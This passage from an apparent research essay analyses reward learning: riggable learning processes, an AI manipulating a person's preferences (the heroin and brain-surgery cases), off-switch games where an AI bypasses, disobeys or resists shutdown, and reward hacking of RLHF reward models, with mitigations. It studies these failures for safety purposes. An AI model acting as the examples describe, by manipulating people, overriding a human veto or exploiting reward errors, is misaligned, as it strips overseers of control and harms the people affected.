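Another approach is to change people so that the bridging law is true of them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence people so that their feedback fits the model the learning algorithm assumes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training an AI on human judgements. This approach might reduce errors of interpretation, but it also means that designers shape the evidence the AI will learn from.

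### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Christiano's argument covers only agents whose learning satisfies his condition, and Armstrong thought most proposed designs did not meet it. For example, designers might define the right destination for a delivery as whatever the user says when asked. If the robot uses more energy to reach the office than to reach the user's home, it would then have a reason to make the user say "home". The user's answer determines the robot's goal instead of giving the robot evidence about a preference.

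Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this distinction into mathematics. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come from beliefs about the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

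A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines which reward function is correct and the AI's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. A process is riggable if the AI can change the expected reward function by choosing a different policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent if the set of possible environments is large enough.

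The main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother always recommends banking and the father always recommends medicine. Succeeding as a banker is easy and gives 10 points under the banker reward, while the child can get only 1 point under the doctor reward. Asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward | Reward function the child adopts | Score that counts |
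|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward function, yet a child who maximises the final score asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do it. A particular riggable agent may not do this in practice, but the structure of its learning doesn't rule it out.

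A reader of Armstrong's post *why we want unbiased learning processes* constructed a similar case with heroin. If the AI injects a person, it will see their ecstasy and adopt a reward function worth 5 for injecting and 7 for asking first. If it asks, the person will refuse, and the AI will adopt a reward function worth −1 for injecting and 1 for asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the AI compares the 5 it would get for injecting with the 1 it would get for asking, so it injects. Unlike the AI in the 2016 heroin model, this one chooses its reward function.

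Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid version of the career problem, in which each move reduces the score by 0.1. When the mother was sure to recommend banking, the riggable agent walked to her before collecting the money and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. It already knew what she would say but could not adopt the banker reward until she said it. When both parents were sure to recommend medicine, the agent asked neither. It went for the money while still undecided between the two careers, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1.

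Conserving expected evidence does not always prevent manipulation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Its chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the rule. The process is influenceable because which side's victory is rewarded depends on the program's action as well as the coin.

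As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from a counterfactual. If an AI is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the AI on, it gains nothing by forging the message. The designers have to define this counterfactual in advance, and a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

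When a person's preferences really change, the AI has a different problem, because it must decide whose judgement counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his initial ratings leaves him alone, but it would keep feeding conspiracies to someone who already believed them at the start. Fixing the reward function at the start removes the incentive to change it, but it also commits the AI to whatever the person wanted on that day.

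### Whether the mugging survives

The brain surgery in *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* does not depend on any of these forms of rigging. The argument below is ours. In the earlier case, the AI performs the surgery even though ε, the probability of the twisted reward R′, is only one in a million. Surgery is worth 2 billion under R′ and −1,000 under the standard reward, and leaving the person alone is worth 100 under both.

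All three compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so ε stays the same whether or not the AI operates. This satisfies conservation of expected evidence. The process is also uninfluenceable under the 2020 definition, because P(R′) is the same in every environment and after every history. One agent does both the estimating and the acting, so there is no naive estimator to exploit.

R′ also meets the requirement that the reward stay fixed, because it is a single function that scores some events differently after surgery, just as a preference for food scores a meal differently after lunch. The AI does not accept a guaranteed loss either, because R′ scores surgery far higher than restraint.

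A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, comes closest to this argument. The commenter imagines an AI with a fixed reward function that depends on how much its teacher smiles. Its learning is unriggable because it is certain of the reward function from the start, but it still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

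Designers could repair the 2016 heroin model by giving the AI a better bridging law. In the surgery case, the AI already assigns a probability of 99.9999 per cent to the correct account of the person. Shah could fairly say that the remaining probability, ε, is part of a bad prior, but any prior that keeps ε above zero has the same defect if the stakes are large enough.

The counterfactual remedy does not help, because R′ and the standard reward agree about everything that happens without surgery. They therefore explain equally well whatever the person would have written in the envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. A limit on behavioural change might do better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline policy, and suggests measuring the shift between probability distributions over actions or rankings. Surgery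 that stops someone eating would produce a large shift on this measure, whichever reward function was correct, but the measure would miss surgery that only makes the person easier to please and leaves their behaviour unchanged.

The strongest objection is that a real assistance game would give the person a chance to speak first. Armstrong notes in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that if the human knows about the danger and can communicate enough, their first action might reveal what they think of manipulation. Someone whose reward function was R′ would be eager for surgery worth 2 billion, so a refusal is evidence against R′.

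How strongly a refusal counts as evidence against R′ depends on the bridging law. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person with R′ would refuse the surgery with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(Ω − 100))), where Ω is the value of the surgery under R′ and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If β is 0.01 and Ω is 2 billion, this probability is a decimal point followed by more than eight million zeros. As Ω increases, the probability shrinks much faster than the stakes grow. An AI that was certain of this law would treat a refusal as nearly conclusive evidence against R′ and leave the person alone.

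But the AI would have to be certain of the law. Suppose it allows a one in a thousand chance that the person would refuse whatever the stakes, out of fear, habit or misunderstanding. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that a planner of this kind can explain the refusal. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises a related doubt, that an AI may not be guaranteed to learn our actual preferences, and gives this as one reason it might not defer to us. After a refusal, the probability of R′ falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. The AI now leaves the person alone if Ω is 2 billion, but it operates if Ω exceeds about 1.1 trillion.

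## The off switch and an AI that waits for permission

In the last example, the person's refusal of surgery was only evidence, and the AI could still perform it if the stakes were high enough. An off switch gives the person more power, because pressing it stops the AI whatever the AI has concluded. But the AI may be able to disable the switch first. Its motive to do so depends on how much it expects to lose through the person's mistakes, and an improbable but enormous reward makes that expected loss large even if mistakes are rare.

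### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action would be good for them. The action's value to the human is U, which may be negative. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

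| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while acting is worth the average of U and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative, and it is worth more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

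Neth illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance Alice will approve, and her average benefit in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob's greater confidence reduces the advantage of asking over booking outright from 8 to 0.5, but Rob still asks.

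The result depends on the human's decision being connected to U. If the switch let the action through with probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth pU on average, which is never more than the better of the other two options. A robot that is certain of U also has no reason to wait for someone who might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Later treatments, including *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), start from the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

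### Adding an improbable large reward

The following calculation is ours. Suppose the action is worth Ω with probability ε and −L otherwise. The human wrongly blocks a good action with probability q and wrongly permits a bad one with probability r. The two options are worth:

- acting: εΩ − (1 − ε)L
- waiting: ε(1 − q)Ω − (1 − ε)rL

Subtracting the second from the first shows that acting beats waiting when

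εqΩ > (1 − ε)(1 − r)L.

The left side is what the AI expects to lose when the human blocks a good action, and the right side is what it expects to save when the human stops a bad one. If ε is one in a million, q is 0.1, r is 0 and L is 100, the AI bypasses the human once Ω exceeds about one billion, even though it is 99.9999 per cent sure that the action is harmful.

| Chance that the human blocks a good action (q) | The AI acts without asking if Ω is above |
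|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 million |
| 0.1 | about 1 billion |
| 0.001 | about 100 billion |
| 0.000001 | about 100 trillion |
| 0 | no finite value |

A human who also lets bad actions through gives the AI less reason to wait. If r is one half, every threshold in the table halves.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general condition for whether the robot should act or wait, given any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the human's reliability when it is good and when it is bad, and the average value of the action in each case. The printed formula has a slip in its first term, but the expected values in the proof lead to the inequality above. An improbable reward affects the choice through the average value of good actions, which has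 no upper limit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch when it is more uncertain about what the human wants. Their analysis of fallible humans assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which makes extreme values very unlikely. With a mean of −100 and a standard deviation of 100, for example, the chance of a value above 1,000 is less than one in 10^27. A bell curve is also symmetric, so widening it adds possible losses as well as gains, which makes the human's veto more useful. In our example, raising Ω from 500 million to 5 billion also increases the AI's uncertainty, since the standard deviation grows from about 500,000 to 5 million, but the AI stops waiting because only the possible gain has grown.

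### A refusal the AI has already predicted

In the surgery case, the unaltered person always refuses. Armstrong's AI knows the person's whole policy, so it knows the answer before it asks. It has already ruled out any hypothesis under which the person would consent, and ε is the probability that remains for the twisted reward. Under every remaining version of the twisted-reward hypothesis, the person refuses an operation that would be good for them, so q is 1. The person also refuses if the operation would be bad, so r is 0.

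Waiting is then worth the same as doing nothing, and the condition for acting becomes εΩ > (1 − ε)L, as if there were no off switch. In the earlier example, surgery changed a life worth 100 into one worth −1,000, so L is 1,100 and the threshold for Ω is again about 1.1 billion.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a more general version of this difficulty. An uncertain AI might accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could instead avoid shutdown, learn as much as possible by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has finished learning, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown from the start.

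Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, but then the AI would also learn nothing about its goal from a person pressing the off switch. If some uncertainty remains that no observation can resolve, the AI averages over it and behaves as though it had one fixed utility function. In an example from Arbital, an AI thinks either paperclips or staples might be the only thing of value. Filling half the universe with each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so the AI has no reason to hand over control. The AI considering surgery is in the same position, because its remaining doubt about the twisted reward does not make the person's veto useful to it.

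### Whether people err less when the stakes are high

One reply is that q should fall as Ω rises, since people take more care over important decisions. Boltzmann rationality, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to model fallible humans, has this property. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/b)), where a larger b (β in the paper) means a more error-prone human.

Under this model, the mugging fails, as it did when the person refused surgery. The product qΩ never exceeds about 0.28b, however large Ω becomes. With b at 50 and ε at one in a million, the AI expects to lose at most 0.000014 through wrongly blocked actions. It expects to avoid losing about 88 by letting the human stop a harmful action worth −100, so it waits. For the AI to act without waiting, b would have to be about 180 million, meaning that the human decides almost at random unless hundreds of millions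 of units are at stake.

The off switch is protected at every value of Ω only if q falls at least as fast as 1/Ω. It will not if some mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, happen at a constant rate. Errors might even become more common as the stakes rise. Bostrom's Pascal grew more suspicious as the mugger offered more livres, and someone told that surgery to stop them eating is worth two billion units will probably refuse more firmly than someone told it is worth 200.

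Being careful also does not make up for missing knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI may avoid the off switch even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal. In the paper's example, an AI has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

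| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human then blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, because they cannot tell it from the modern code that crashes the computer. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Multiplying every number in the table by a billion would not stop the human from blocking working legacy code when the AI always asks.

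Garber and colleagues prove that the AI never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows. They also show that simple remedies can backfire, because giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which the AI in an assistance game shuts down when it should. One is that the human never requests shutdown when it is not needed, which means q is exactly 0 in the notation used here.

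### Disobedience as a feature

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a good robot should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a human gives an order at every step. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then decides whether to follow the latest one.

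The best robot in this model acts on the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the human's orders. On average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys, and it always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. It gains more in the long run with a less rational human, although it takes longer to learn what that human wants.

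These results assume bounded rewards and an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues compare this robot with a maximum-likelihood robot, which adopts whichever reward function makes the human's orders most probable, regardless of how plausible that function was beforehand. With a suitable limit on the size of its estimates, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever some permitted reward function would make that order the best one. The robot that averages may disobey even the first order if its prior is bad enough.

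A small probability of a very large reward is such a prior. Suppose the human's first order is to stop, and the AI thinks that someone who would benefit from the action would give this order by mistake 10 per cent of the time. The probability that the action is good then falls from one in a million to about one in ten million. If Ω is 2 billion, acting still has an expected value of about 200 − 100 = 100, so the AI disobeys. It disobeys whenever Ω is above about one billion, which is also the threshold for acting without asking, because an AI that can ignore a refusal does so under exactly the condition that would have made it avoid the off switch.

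Maximum likelihood would make the AI stop here, because a person is more likely to order it to stop if the action is harmful. It does not help with the surgery, because all the remaining hypotheses predict the person's refusal equally well.

Milli and colleagues also tested robots with inaccurate models. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few. That advice may not suit an AI that averages over unbounded rewards, since some hypothesis could assign an enormous value to each extra feature.

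The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in the experiment) and checks whether it would have chosen to follow a first order from this human. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying.

### When the model itself is wrong

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Carey asks what happens if programmers make a mistake in the AI's reward function. In Carey's example, a human preference θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the AI believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

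The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever θ is, since 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. Nothing the human says about θ can change its choice, and neither can a request to shut down. When θ is 1, which happens in half of the faulty cases, the result is −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Because no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

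Carey then supposes that the designers force the AI to obey shutdown commands. The human can now order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct AI shut down, and nobody gains anything. Compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down, an approach similar to Armstrong's indifference methods, works if avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts.

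The reassuring theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues assume that the AI has the right beliefs about θ given the evidence, but people need an off switch most when that assumption has failed. Carey adds that the test period proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss a serious error. Suppose an AI records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good action every time, concludes that it has predicted the human perfectly, and then takes the bad one.

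Carey's faulty AI is completely confident in a false reward function with fairly ordinary reward values. The AI considering surgery is nearly certain of the true reward function, so the flaw in its prior would be extremely hard to detect by testing its predictions.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Such a module would not multiply ε by Ω. But the AI must still have no incentive to remove it. If the module alone prevents an action with expected value εΩ − (1 − ε)L, the AI has an incentive of that size to remove it.

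*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related negative result about corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept shutdown and correction. It considers environments where an agent can change its own reward to a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. No agent that maximises a single sum of rewards can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every such environment. The paper proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent uses its task reward only after its safety rewards have ruled out unsafe actions. With this ordering, no increase in the task reward could justify disabling the off switch.

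### Neth's two doubts

Neth argues that the off-switch result depends on strong assumptions even when there is no programming error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free information never has a negative expected value. An agent that learns something before choosing either keeps the same best action and loses nothing, or switches to one it expects to be better. Good's theorem assumes a finite set of possible states, free information and an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

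Neth's first doubt is whether an AI will value learning, because some of these assumptions may be false. Designers might want an AI to be averse to risk, as many people are, and so give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Or they might want it to use ranges of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to receive free information. The risk-averse agent, for instance, may give extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it.

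An ordinary expected-utility maximiser might also doubt that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Real systems will have to approximate it, and they are also physical machines that can malfunction. Neth argues that if an AI assigns any probability above zero to updating wrongly, it should refuse to learn in some situation.

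His second doubt is that an AI that does value learning may not be certain to learn our actual preferences. Alice might lie about the hotel or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose Rob is again 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, and her answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability e. Asking is now worth

0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent.

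This does not contradict Good's theorem, because deferring to Alice is different from learning what she says. If e is 2 per cent, asking Alice and obeying her answer is worth 39.68. If Rob could listen and then decide for itself, it would book the hotel whatever she said, which is worth 40. Rob's expected loss comes from giving up the option to ignore her, not from listening to her.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to trust an unreliable answer if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers could not specify the right reward function. If the AI's deference depends on its prior, designers have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. They could make the AI ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but it would then perform badly at tasks that require a realistic understanding of people, such as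 the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth argues that even if failures to defer are rare, a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. He also argues that misleading answers are common enough to make failures fairly likely. He therefore sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions lead to strong guarantees but may not describe real AI systems, while weaker, more realistic assumptions prove very little.

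### Which conditions a huge reward affects

Of these conditions, a huge reward most directly affects the AI's access to people's preferences. If r is 0, our AI waits only if the error rate is at most (1 − ε)L/(εΩ). With ε at one in a million and L at 100, this limit is about 10 per cent if Ω is one billion and 0.01 per cent if Ω is one trillion. If rewards have no upper bound, any error rate above zero is too high in some cases. Neth shows that any error rate can stop an AI from deferring if the AI is confident enough that its action is good. With an unbounded reward, the AI can refuse to defer even when it is almost certain that its action is bad.

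The assumptions of free learning and correct updating become fragile for the same reason. With Ω at one trillion, the possible reward adds one million to the expected value of acting. Losing a ten-thousandth of that lowers the expected value by 100, which is the most the AI could gain from a perfectly reliable answer. If the reward accumulates evenly over 80 years, a three-day delay is enough to make asking worse than acting without asking. A chance of slightly more than one in 10,000 that the AI would misinterpret a yes and abandon a good plan has the same effect.

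A single twisted reward with a finite Ω does not violate the condition that there are finitely many states, so Good's theorem still holds. The AI is willing to hear the person's answer if asking doesn't itself reduce its reward and it can ignore the answer. An AI that considers infinitely many reward functions without an upper bound may violate the condition, because its expected values can be infinite or undefined, as in the extension of de Blanc's results to rewards. If asking and not asking both have infinite value, or neither has a defined value, comparing them gives the AI no reason to ask.

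## Language models trained on learned rewards with extreme errors

Developers train language models to maximise a reward learned from people, rather than to weigh hypotheses about what a person wants, as the AI in the surgery and off-switch examples does. The learned reward can be badly wrong about unusual answers. If it gives a very rare answer an enormous score, training may favour that answer for much the same reason that Armstrong's AI favours surgery.

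### The reward model and the KL penalty

Developers first use human comparisons, as in the method Van Roy describes, to train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one score. They then adjust the language model, which is now the policy, so that its answers score well. A policy that maximised the score alone might exploit the reward model's errors, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the average of

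r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the new policy, π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The sum is over all possible answers, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the original model gave one of two answers half the time and the new model gives it 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

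Human comparisons provide little information about how high a very high score should be. Under the logistic model, people choose the lower-scored answer about once in 22,000 comparisons if the other answer leads by 10 points, and about once in 485 million if it leads by 20. A few thousand comparisons would look the same in both cases, and also if the lead were a million points, so they could not correct a reward model that mistakenly gave an answer a million-point lead.

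### A rare answer with an enormous score

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty protects against such mistakes. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

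Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If the true values are light-tailed, the real quality of such policies ends up no higher than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

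Suppose, to use our own numbers, that ordinary answers score about 0, while one worthless answer scores a million and has a probability of 10^−12 under the original model. A policy that raises this probability to 0.0005 adds 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500 to its average score. Its divergence from the original model is only about 0.01 nats, and it answers as before 99.95 per cent of the time. If still higher scores exist, and their probability falls with the square of the score, the same gain requires even less divergence.

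| Score of the rare answer | Original probability | New probability | Added to the average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−12 | 5 × 10^−4 | 500 | about 0.01 |
| 10^9 | 10^−18 | 5 × 10^−7 | 500 | about 0.00001 |
| 10^12 | 10^−24 | 5 × 10^−10 | 500 | about 0.00000002 |

An exponential tail would make the KL penalty effective. If the probability of a score s were e^−s, the answer with a score of a million would have an original probability of e^−1,000,000. Raising that probability to 0.0005 would add about 500 nats of KL divergence, so with β at 1 the penalty would roughly equal the gain in average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit, provided it has no upper bound.

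The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. A model that gives an answer with probability 10^−12 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it in a billion attempts, so training would probably have to reach it through less extreme answers of the same kind. The policy in the first row is also not the best one under a penalty with β at 1, because always giving the rare answer would add a million points for a penalty of 27.6 nats.

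Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow during training, which might still let real quality improve. They worry more about what happens if developers hold the divergence at a fixed limit. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme that error is. Once most of the score comes from exploiting errors, the policy loses little score if its ordinary answers get worse.

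### Scores in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails, using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored these with Starling.

Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly like a bell curve, which has light tails. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify, but no practical language model writes random tokens.

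Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best text they found scored about 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and Llama's probability of generating it was about e^−1,340. A policy that used this text 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 points. The paper gives the gain as 0.026, which does not match the paper's formula. A policy could gain far more for the same divergence by favouring ordinary answers with high scores.

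This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The errors are also probably not independent of true quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that real quality falls if a policy optimises a learned reward too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the dependence between error and quality explains why this happens even with light tails. Language models can therefore exploit reward models without any extreme scores.

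More recent work has not overturned the measurement. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for, so they had to create heavy-tailed rewards to study them.

### An improbable outcome and an improbable hypothesis

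In catastrophic Goodhart, as in the mugging, a large enough number outweighs a small probability, and the designers may never have meant to allow a number that large. But the two small probabilities measure different things. In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, ε is the AI's degree of belief in a hypothesis about what someone wants. In our example, 10^−12 is the probability that the original model gives a certain answer. The reward model scores that answer at a million points, with no allowance for the chance that the score is wrong.

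Heavy tails are also more dangerous in language model training than in the surgery example, because training can raise the probability of an answer, while the surgical AI cannot raise ε. In the table above, probabilities fall with the square of the score, so the answer with a score of a million originally contributes only 10^−12 × 10^6 = 0.000001 to the average. The KL penalty still fails when probabilities fall this fast, because the policy can make that answer 500 million times as common with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats.

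A KL penalty would not reliably stop the surgery either. In the earlier case, operating is worth about 900 more to the AI than leaving the person alone. If the original policy would operate with probability 10^−12, a policy that always operates incurs a penalty of 27.6β, which outweighs the gain only if β is above about 33.

Reward models that represent their own doubt come closer to Armstrong's case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores. They then derive an effective reward for training, which in its pessimistic form is

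−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible scores. Removing both minus signs gives an optimistic version, and the plain average is the limit as β grows. Suppose, with our numbers, that an answer has a one in a million chance of being worth 2 billion and is otherwise worth −1,000, the same stakes as the surgery.

| Rule for combining the possible scores, with β at 100 | Effective reward |
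|---|---|
| Plain average | about 1,000 |
| Pessimistic | about −1,000 |
| Optimistic | about 2 billion |

The plain average reproduces the mugging. Under the pessimistic rule, the possible 2 billion has almost no effect, and neither would 2 trillion, because exp(−r/β) is practically zero for any large r. Developers who average several reward models therefore use, on a small scale, the rule that motivates Armstrong's AI, while those who take the lowest score do not. Hahami and colleagues show that both practices are limiting cases of the pessimistic formula.

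### Limiting the influence of extreme scores

Zhang and colleagues tested how heavy tails affect training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a reward model whose scores they had raised to a power of up to 10, keeping each score's sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561 but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

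With a KL penalty and stretched scores, the training score generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they attacked the reward model directly. The stronger model was also a reward model, so the experiment measures agreement with a better evaluator rather than with people.

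Our first example shows why the choice of divergence matters. Raising the answer's probability from 10^−12 to 0.0005 gives a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but an order-2 Rényi divergence, log Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), of about 12.4 nats. If developers limit the Rényi divergence to 0.01 nats, the policy can raise the probability only to about 10^−7, which adds 0.1 to the average score instead of 500. The answers in the other two rows would also add only about 0.1 each.

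Instead of training the policy on the scores, developers can use best-of-n, which draws several answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,000 draws per prompt, an answer with probability 10^−12 would turn up about once in a billion prompts. Best-of-n can still select more common errors, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that rare, extreme scores can dominate the selection. It estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores separately for each prompt. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using labelled outcomes to audit the highest-scoring answers, since scores alone do not show whether an answer is good.

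A simpler change is to limit the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They subtract a reference answer's score from an answer's score and apply the logistic function to the difference, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those of the model before this training.

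| Reward used in training | Win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

A model as good as before would win 50 per cent of the time, so training on the original score made the model much worse and the logistic reward improved it. Clipping failed, so not every limit on the reward helps. One likely reason is that the permitted range rose with the average score, so the policy could keep raising its reward by exploiting the same errors.

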